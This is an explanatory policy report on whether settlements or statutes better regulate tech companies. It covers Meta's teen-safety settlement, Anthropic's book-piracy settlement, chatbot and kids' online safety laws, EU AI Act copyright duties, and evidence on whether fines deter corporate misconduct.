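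Both bills would let young users opt out of personalized feeds, and neither would require platforms to check everyone's age, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). Their duties would apply to users a platform knows are minors, so in this respect they would require less than Meta has accepted. The KIDS Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further, according to POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, so it would leave New York's stricter rules in place.

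Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin tried another route, filing children's safety measures as amendments to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. The Senate would still have had to select and adopt the amendments.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any operator that offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must also issue a reminder at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

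Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, along with a court order and lawyers' fees. This combines liability with regulation. Legislators define the duty in advance, so a family does not have to persuade a court that a chatbot company owed its child any care, but nobody enforces the duty until an injured person sues.

The size of the damages depends heavily on how many people sue. Character.AI had more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. If they were spread across states by population, about 240,000 would be in California. One violation and one injury per account would bring damages of $240 million, more than five times the cash that Character.AI is raising from its bankruptcy sale. A single family with one violation and no provable loss would get $1,000, which might not justify suing even with its lawyers'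 fees paid. As with pirated books, large damages would depend on class actions, but injuries from chatbots vary more from person to person, which makes a class harder to form.

New York leaves enforcement of its AI companion law to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on an injured person coming forward, but a penalty of that size would matter little to Google or Meta.

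Both statutes are about a year old, and the best-known public cases have relied on other laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI mainly under the state's consumer-protection law, and Pennsylvania sued it over the unlicensed practice of medicine. The New Mexico court order against Meta is stricter than California's statute in one respect, because it forbids romantic conversations with minors, even ones that are not sexually explicit.

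Congress has begun to consider chatbots as well. In the same August session as KOSA, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The House package left out a provision the technology industry wanted, which would have overridden state AI laws. The package therefore would not override California's statute, though later bills could.

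### Training data

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, in the EU. Since August 2, 2025, a provider releasing a new model has had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would need $50 billion in annual revenue for its maximum fine to match Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

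Four months is too short to judge enforcement, but the duties themselves have limits. The Commission's template for the summary asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not for a list of titles, so a novelist may not learn whether a model trained on a particular book. The summary also covers only content used in training, so it would not have revealed the pirated books that Anthropic stored and never trained on, which were central to Judge Alsup's ruling.

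Under a 2019 EU directive, developers and anyone else with lawful access to works may copy them for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out, except when universities and similar bodies mine for research. A European novelist can therefore refuse permission to a company that has bought the book, which an American novelist cannot do under Judge Alsup's ruling. The lawful access requirement also rules out copying from pirate libraries.

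The opt-out is hard to use. For works online, it generally has to be machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was in a dataset for training image generators. The website had prohibited automated copying in ordinary English, but the court was not persuaded that software could have understood this in 2021, when the copying took place. Authors also cannot easily control copies on other people's websites.

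A developer can mine text lawfully and still infringe copyright afterwards. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which represents German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine songs, and that the mining exception did not cover this memorization. Claims over memorized text could therefore lead to settlements in Europe even where the training was legal. Fines under the AI Act do not go to authors, who have to sue for compensation under national law.

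Some governments have considered a statutory licence, under which AI developers may train on any work without asking but must pay a fee. The US has had a similar licence for recordings of songs since 1909. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence for AI, with fees based on a company's revenue, a central body to distribute the money, and no opt-out for copyright owners. Australia rejected a copyright exception that would have allowed data mining without payment in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to study paid licensing. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office preferred to let the voluntary licensing market develop first.

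A revenue-based fee would help start-ups. At 1%, a company with revenue of $1 million would owe $10,000, enough to license only two books at HarperCollins' price. A statutory licence would also pay authors who got nothing from Anthropic because their publishers never registered their books in the US. But somebody would have to set the rate and divide the money among millions of works, and authors who object to AI training would lose the right to refuse it.

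### How statutes fail

Legislators can weaken a law before anyone has to obey it. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Less than a week before, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The delay left companies that had spent money preparing for the high-risk rules worse off than those that had waited. The act's copyright duties went ahead.

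A court order sets Meta's deadlines, so friendly legislators cannot delay them. But federal policy still affects some of Meta's obligations. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has to build its model for detecting children under 13 only as long as the Federal Trade Commission keeps its current policy on enforcing the children's privacy law. The duty could lapse if a future commission withdraws that policy.

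Courts are the other main threat to US statutes. A judge blocked Virginia's statutory time limit for teenagers, but they will get a limit on Meta's apps because Meta agreed to one. By agreeing, Meta gave up the chance to challenge the terms as it has challenged California's law. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objects that attorneys general are using the settlement to achieve "what they could not do through legislation", Roll Call reported. Kosseff adds that Meta cannot waive its users' rights. To support his charge of jawboning, he cites a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use state power to suppress speech they dislike. A New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association. The states' lawsuit was at least as strong a threat, though it concerned Meta's own products.

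These dates do not show that settlements are quicker than legislation. Australia's parliament passed its law in November 2024, and platforms had to comply a little over a year later. New York's governor signed the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, and the age-check rules begin 31 months later. The states settled with Meta 34 months after filing their complaint, and Meta has up to another year to introduce age checks. The settlement does, however, avoid the further delay that would follow if Meta challenged the rules.

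The settlement's narrow reach is a more serious weakness. "A settlement binds one defendant, but it sets no standard for an industry," Representative Erin Houchin told a House subcommittee in September. Australia's law has covered the whole market since it took effect, but its modest results so far show that broad coverage achieves little if age checks fail.

### Do settlements speed up or slow down legislation?

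A settlement could slow legislation by making the problem look solved, or speed it up by showing that the rules are feasible. Both main steps in Congress in 2026, the House vote and the Senate committee's approval, came before the Meta deal. Neither bill became law in the three months after the deal. This is weak evidence that the settlement delayed them, because midterm elections took up much of the autumn and Congress had failed to pass similar bills for years.

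Supporters kept calling for legislation after the settlement. On the day of the deal, KOSA's sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year. Representative Kathy Castor suggested putting parts of the settlement into law to bind every platform. *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (Hagen, 2026) reported that campaigners in Connecticut were still pressing for KOSA a month later. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* described growing momentum in October. But all these people already wanted a law before the settlement, so their statements are not evidence that the settlement changed any votes.

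Meta's position may matter more. It has a reason to support a federal time limit, because a law could put the same limits on its rivals without triggering the contingent payment. However, federal proposals have generally gone no further than tools that let users set their own limits, according to Zweifel-Keegan, so Meta could support the settlement's terms and still oppose KOSA's duty of care.

Earlier cases suggest that revelations and pending lawsuits do more to produce laws than settlements do. California passed its main privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, and the law's text mentions the scandal. Facebook did not settle with the Federal Trade Commission until a year later, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first major suit against Character.AI, campaigned for California's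 chatbot bill. The governor signed it in October 2025, three months before her case settled.

If that pattern holds, a settlement can remove some of the pressure by stopping new evidence from coming out in court. Meta's trial stopped a day after the slide about accepting fines appeared. Legislators could still summon witnesses, but they will get less evidence from the shortened trial than they would have from a full one.

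Large payouts can prompt legislators to weaken a law. Illinois's biometric law had cost Facebook $650 million, and in 2023 the state's highest court ruled that companies could owe damages for every scan of the same person. In August 2024 the legislature limited damages to one award per person but kept the requirement to obtain consent.

The table compares the main settlements and statutes.

| Settlement or statute | Who is covered | How long it lasts | What the public can see | How it can change |
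|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta settlement | Facebook and Instagram in the participating states and territories | Ten years for most terms, five for the initial time limits | The agreement, but not the audit reports | A court can modify it |
| Anthropic settlement | Anthropic and the owners of the listed books | Past conduct only | The terms, the list of works and the lawyers' fees | Fixed once the court approved it |
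| Tobacco settlement | Companies that signed | No end date | The agreement and millions of company documents | The parties have to agree |
| Australia's minimum-age law | All age-restricted platforms in the country | No end date | Compliance reports and survey results | Parliament can amend it, and the minister can adjust who is covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | All platforms in the EU, with more duties for the largest | No end date | Risk assessments and audit reports, with some passages removed | EU legislators must agree, but the Commission can update its guidance |
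| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Platforms that show minors personalized feeds | No end date | The law and the detailed rules | The attorney general can revise the rules |
| California's chatbot law | All companion chatbots offered in the state | No end date | Each operator's suicide-prevention procedure | The legislature can amend it |
| EU AI Act's copyright duties | All general-purpose models offered in the EU | No end date | A summary of training content | EU legislators must agree |

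## Do the payments deter, or do they set a price?

Both statutes and settlements can make companies pay for harmful conduct. That prospect deters harm only if people respond to a penalty by doing less of what it punishes, and in one well-known experiment people did more of it.

### The day-care study

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. After 12 weeks the six centers dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

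| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the increase. The parents' contracts did not say what would happen if they came late, so parents may have avoided being late for fear of something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favor they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. It was cheap, since 10 shekels was about what a babysitter charged for half an hour.

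Both explanations also account for what happened when the fine ended. Parents either still knew that the centers were lenient or still thought of late care as something for sale, which was now free. The data could not show which explanation was right.

Gneezy and Rustichini got the same result when they repeated the experiment in ten centers and recorded each family separately. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) found that lateness rose again after the fine began and rose further after it ended. It increased most among families who had often been late before. But when other researchers described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. The field experiments are better evidence of behavior because parents paid real fines, but they cover at most 20 centers in one country and tested only a very small fine. Gneezy and Rustichini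 accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

Unlike these parents, who were certain to be caught if they came late, a company often has a good chance of not being caught. The explanation about favors depends on guilt. Employees may feel guilty, but that probably counts for less in a decision that lawyers and finance staff review.

The explanation about information applies better here. Before Anthropic settled, a developer that had pirated books might have feared paying anything from $750 to $150,000 per work. It now knows that Anthropic paid about $3,100 per work. The settlement may therefore encourage developers that had feared the maximum and deter those that had expected never to pay.

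Meta's consent judgment also carries a more serious threat than the day-care centers' fines did, because no one has said in advance what the penalty for breaking it would be.

### Do companies offend again?

Some evidence suggests that large companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, found that reports of suspicious financial activity, consumer complaints about financial companies, and whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission all increased in the US over a decade, as did repeat offending by public companies. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue.

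One would expect this pattern if fines were too small to deter large companies, but it doesn't prove that they are. Complaints can increase because reporting becomes easier. A large company also has more employees and lines of business, so it has more opportunities to break the law even if it tries as hard as a smaller one to prevent violations.

Studies of particular offenses give lower rates. *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) found that of 240 companies US authorities had prosecuted for bribing foreign officials or for related offenses, 13, or about 5%, were repeat offenders. The count misses companies that offended again without getting caught. If authorities detected only a third of repeat offenses, the true number would be about 39, or 16%.

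Price-fixing is the most encouraging case for deterrence. Repeat offending was once common in the US, but there appears to have been none since 1999, according to PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026). That year a court sentenced a foreign national to prison for price-fixing for the first time. Penalties rose considerably for both companies and individuals, so their effects are hard to separate, and some cartels may have gone undetected. Still, a company cannot serve a prison sentence for an executive, and none of the settlements with Meta or Anthropic imposed a similar penalty.

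Companies can also undo penalties aimed at their managers. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models shareholders who set a manager's pay and a manager who then chooses how much harmful activity to undertake. Suppose misconduct earns a company $100 million and the manager owns 1% of the shares. The manager gains $1 million, so an expected personal fine of $1.5 million is enough to prevent it. But the company can double the manager's stake to 2% and reduce the salary to compensate. The manager then gains $2 million, which is more than the expected fine, and goes ahead.

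Their model also suggests that discounts for companies that report themselves can backfire. If misconduct earns 100 and the full penalty is 150, a company that expects to be caught avoids it. If self-reporting cuts the penalty to 60, the company can commit the misconduct, report it and keep 40. The authorities learn about the misconduct sooner, but there may be more of it.

The model starts from cases where misconduct is profitable even after penalties, so it can explain how deterrence fails but not how often. As evidence of how often, Admati and colleagues cite estimates that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected, and that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, remain profitable after the fines.

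Authorities sometimes reduce a penalty because they worry that the company cannot afford it. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, & Capital Structure* reports that 20.5% of solvent companies and 54.2% of financially distressed ones received such reductions in criminal penalties. A company that has borrowed heavily may therefore expect to pay less for the same offense, which weakens deterrence even before bankruptcy.

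### European data-protection fines

European regulators have imposed many fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but the figures don't clearly show whether the fines deter. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that surveys the fines every year, put the 2025 total at about €1.2 billion, close to the total for 2024. Organizations reported an average of 443 data breaches a day, up 22% on the year before. Companies may have become more careless, but hackers may also have become more active, or companies may have become better at reporting breaches, as the law requires.

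Meta received six of the ten largest GDPR fines and paid €2.5 billion, more than half the total for all companies, according to TechRadar's *GDPR violations have cost companies billions since being introduced*. Repeated fines don't prove that Meta treats them as a price, because privacy investigations can take years and a later fine may punish conduct from before an earlier one. To show that a fine failed to deter Meta, a researcher would have to find the same practice continuing after Meta paid the fine.

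Carlos Salas, an expert at the security company NordLayer, told TechRadar that businesses across industries had changed how they handle data and invested in security. NordLayer sells to such businesses. The law's other requirements could also have produced the same changes without fines.

A better study would compare similar companies with and without a fine, before and after the regulator's decision. The public record makes this difficult. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, cites research on 23 data-protection authorities, some of which publish their fines only selectively. A researcher could easily count a company as unfined when its regulator had not published the fine. Without such a comparison, the European record is better evidence of how much regulators collect than of whether the fines work.

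### What share prices show

Investors have a financial reason to estimate what a penalty will cost, so commentators often treat a rising share price as proof that the penalty was light. Researchers use a more careful method called an event study. They estimate how much the share price would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and attribute the remaining change to the news. The price changes below are not corrected for market movements.

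| News | Change in Facebook's or Meta's share price |
|---|---|
| Press reports of the $5 billion FTC penalty, July 12, 2019 | Up 1.8% at the close |
| FTC announces the penalty, July 24, 2019 | Up 1.1% at the close |
| New Mexico jury imposes $375 million, March 24, 2026 | Up 0.8% to 5% after hours |
| Multistate settlement, August 26, 2026 | Up 1.07% at the close |

The first of these is the clearest. Facebook's shares were roughly flat until reports of the penalty appeared about 30 minutes before the market closed, according to The Lowdown Blog (2019), so little else could have caused the rise that followed. The rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty, according to MIT Technology Review.

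Facebook warned investors in April 2019 that a large fine was coming. Abbruzzese (2019), in *Facebook faces political blowback for a new reason*, reported that the company still gained about $40 billion in value. But the warning came in an earnings report, so investors were also reacting to its business results. By July they had reason to fear a bigger penalty, because the FTC had originally considered tens of billions of dollars, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* (2019). The official announcement later that month, which preceded the 1.1% rise reported by SiliconANGLE (2019), gave investors little new information about the amount.

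Sources disagree about how much Meta's shares rose after the New Mexico jury's verdict. Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press report of a 5% rise in early after-hours trading, while AllMind's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in New Mexico trial* gave 0.8%. Prices can change quickly after hours because fewer people are trading. The jury had imposed less than a fifth of what the state wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that investors also seemed unconcerned by the further $567 million the judge ordered in August.

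Meta's shares were down 0.4% in early trading on the day of the multistate settlement, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026), but closed up 1.07% at $576.14, according to Webull. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that Meta had avoided a possible much larger loss at trial and kept its personalized feeds and ad targeting.

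A company's value can rise when it settles even though the penalty hurts it. Suppose investors think a company has a 50% chance of losing $40 million in court, so they value it at $20 million less than they otherwise would. If it then settles for $15 million, its value rises by $5 million, but it is still worth $15 million less than if nobody had sued.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Meta. A 1.07% rise on a market value of $1.46 trillion is about $15 billion. The guaranteed payment costs Meta about $9 billion after accounting for tax and the delay in payment. If the settlement caused the entire rise, investors must have expected the states' claims to cost at least $24 billion, which is the average cost of a 12% chance of losing $200 billion. This is only an illustration, because a share can move 1% on an ordinary day. But it shows that investors could have taken the lawsuit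 seriously and still welcomed the settlement.

We also cannot tell from a share price whether the conduct was profitable, because the price already includes any profit the company made from it. The rise does suggest that investors did not expect the conduct terms to damage Meta's business much. Rossini (2026) reports in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that Meta told investors the settlement would not change its financial guidance beyond a single quarterly expense.

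Investors sometimes react badly. On one day in late March 2026, Meta's shares fell 8.2%, cutting its market value by roughly $120 billion, according to Barchart. Snap fell 11.4% and Reddit 8.7%. That month a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of many similar lawsuits by individuals. Fear of those suits could explain why the social media companies fell together. But Roku, which sells streaming devices, also fell 5.3%, so other news may have contributed.

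### How large the gain would have to be

Misconduct is profitable when the gain is larger than the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. We know what Meta and Anthropic agreed to pay, but not what they gained or what chance each would have estimated, when it acted, of being caught and made to pay. The table shows how large the gain would have to be for the conduct to have been profitable at three different probabilities of having to pay.

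| Payment | 25% chance of paying | 50% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's guaranteed payment, $9 billion after tax and delay | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Meta's full payment, $12.8 billion after tax and delay | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Anthropic's settlement, $1.5 billion | $375 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |

The table assumes that the companies correctly predicted the size of the payment. A company that expected a bill of $100 billion would have needed a much larger gain, even if it later settled for less.

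For Meta, the largest threshold for the guaranteed payment is $9 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $900 million a year, or 1.5% of Meta's 2025 profit and about 4% of its 2018 profit. The real threshold is lower because Meta would have earned the money years before paying. At 5% interest, about $715 million a year for ten years would be enough. If the chance of paying were also only 25%, that would fall to about $180 million.

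Keeping teenagers on the apps for longer plausibly brought in that much. They see more advertisements, and some stay as adults, when Meta can earn more from them. But the relevant gain is only the part that came from the disputed features and statements. For example, plastic-surgery filters earned Meta nothing extra from a teenager who would have used Instagram just as much without them. Meta could estimate the gain from its own experiments, such as the one on hiding like counts, but outsiders cannot.

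The chance of paying probably looked low when Meta designed these features, because Section 230 had protected platforms for decades. It looks higher now that two courts have allowed at least some design claims. The same $9 billion would therefore deter a platform choosing its features today more than it would have deterred Meta a decade ago.

Part of Anthropic's gain is easier to estimate. On the earlier assumptions, buying all seven million copies would have cost at most about $350 million, slightly less than the $375 million threshold at a 25% chance of paying. Saving the purchase price would therefore have made piracy worthwhile only if the company thought its chance of paying was lower than that. The time it saved may have been worth far more, and $375 million is about 0.02% of what Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market.

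But nobody in 2021 could count on that valuation, and a failed start-up would have paid the authors nothing. If Anthropic was certain to be sued but gave itself a 10% chance of becoming rich enough to pay, its expected payment would have been $150 million, about the price of seven million books at $20 each. A $1.5 billion settlement can deter an established company that wants to save money on books but have much less effect on a start-up in a hurry.

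### Costs outside the payment

The table understates what misconduct costs if a settlement leaves other claimants free to sue. In the Los Angeles case, the jury awarded one young woman $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%, or $4.2 million. Her case was the first of nearly 2,500 in the same California proceeding (Lichtenberg 2026, *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*). If Meta owed every plaintiff the same amount, the total would be about $10.5 billion, more than its guaranteed payment to the states.

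The actual total will probably be smaller, because Meta is appealing the first verdict, some plaintiffs will lose, and others will settle for less. If the average payment were a tenth as large, the total would be about $1 billion. But these suits could still raise the payment from less than the gain to more than the gain, and they do not include the school districts' claims. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reported that the company has since settled another addiction suit.

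Internal documents make these follow-on suits more dangerous for a company, because evidence that one plaintiff obtains can help the next. The company therefore has a reason to pay more to end a trial early. Meta settled before Mark Zuckerberg gave his scheduled testimony, according to PBS. Rossini points out that the public lost part of the record, including evidence about how Meta's lawyers handled its research on young users. Avoiding that publicity was worth something to Meta, but nobody can say how much of the $17.1 billion was for that purpose.

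Settlement amounts also don't include the time executives lose to litigation. Preparing for trial takes senior staff away from their normal work, and an embarrassing cross-examination could make it harder to hire people or win over legislators. These burdens may deter an individual executive more than a payment by shareholders does. They are largest before a settlement, though, so a company can avoid many of them by settling early.

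Complying with the conduct terms also costs Meta money. Meta says its privacy program after 2019 cost more than that year's penalty. If the new terms cost as much as the settlement payment, the total would double. Meta's shares rose, which suggests that investors expected a lower total, but they may have underestimated a time limit that has not fully taken effect.

### Companies that nobody has sued yet

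A settlement that comes too late to change the defendant's decisions can still deter other companies. On the day Meta's shares rose, shares in Alphabet, which owns YouTube, fell about 1.4% and Snap's fell more than 8%, according to The News International. Investors may have thought these companies now faced a greater risk of lawsuits or limits on teenagers' use. Snap's fall is harder to interpret because, as Webull notes, Pennsylvania had sued it the day before. Alphabet's fall is small enough to be ordinary market movement.

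A company's share price can fall without the company changing its conduct. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's decision to settle proves "the prospect of paying real money works". It does show that a trial can lead a company to settle. The test of deterrence is whether YouTube, Snap or a new chatbot company removes a harmful feature before anyone sues. YouTube has refused to adopt Meta's terms, which is a reason for doubt, although it could still make other changes to reduce its risk.

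Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that other platforms will also find it harder to call Meta's new safety measures impossible. A company that ignores a measure its competitor already uses may fare worse in court, which makes doing nothing riskier even if the settlement payment stays the same.

### When penalties deter useful conduct

Larger payments can do harm when companies cannot tell exactly what the law forbids, because they may give up useful activities to stay safe. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 books it has bought. It is 99% sure this is lawful, but fears a 1% chance that a jury will find willful infringement and award the maximum of $150,000 a book. The expected damages are $150 million, or 75 times what it paid for the books at $20 each. The developer may decide not to use them, even if its model would have benefited the public and done little harm to authors.

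Rules with high fixed costs can have a similar effect on small companies. In 2017 researchers predicted that small companies would spend an average of $550,000 complying with the GDPR, according to Amazon (2025). That is 11% of revenue for a company with $5 million in sales, but less than 0.001% of Meta's. Amazon was summarizing an evidence review, Decarolis and Firullo's *Unlocking growth*, which linked the law to higher data-management costs and lower investment, but also to better transparency for users.

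Amazon has an interest in the argument, since it was fined €746 million under the same law. The findings concern the whole law, including the cost of complying with it, so they do not show that fines alone reduced investment. Some of the lost investment may have been in businesses that depended on using people's data without consent, in which case the law worked as legislators intended.

A rule is most likely to deter useful conduct when lawful and unlawful versions of an activity are hard to tell apart. KOSA's broad duty of care carries that risk, as its critics warn. A ban on taking books from pirate libraries carries much less, because a developer can still buy the books.
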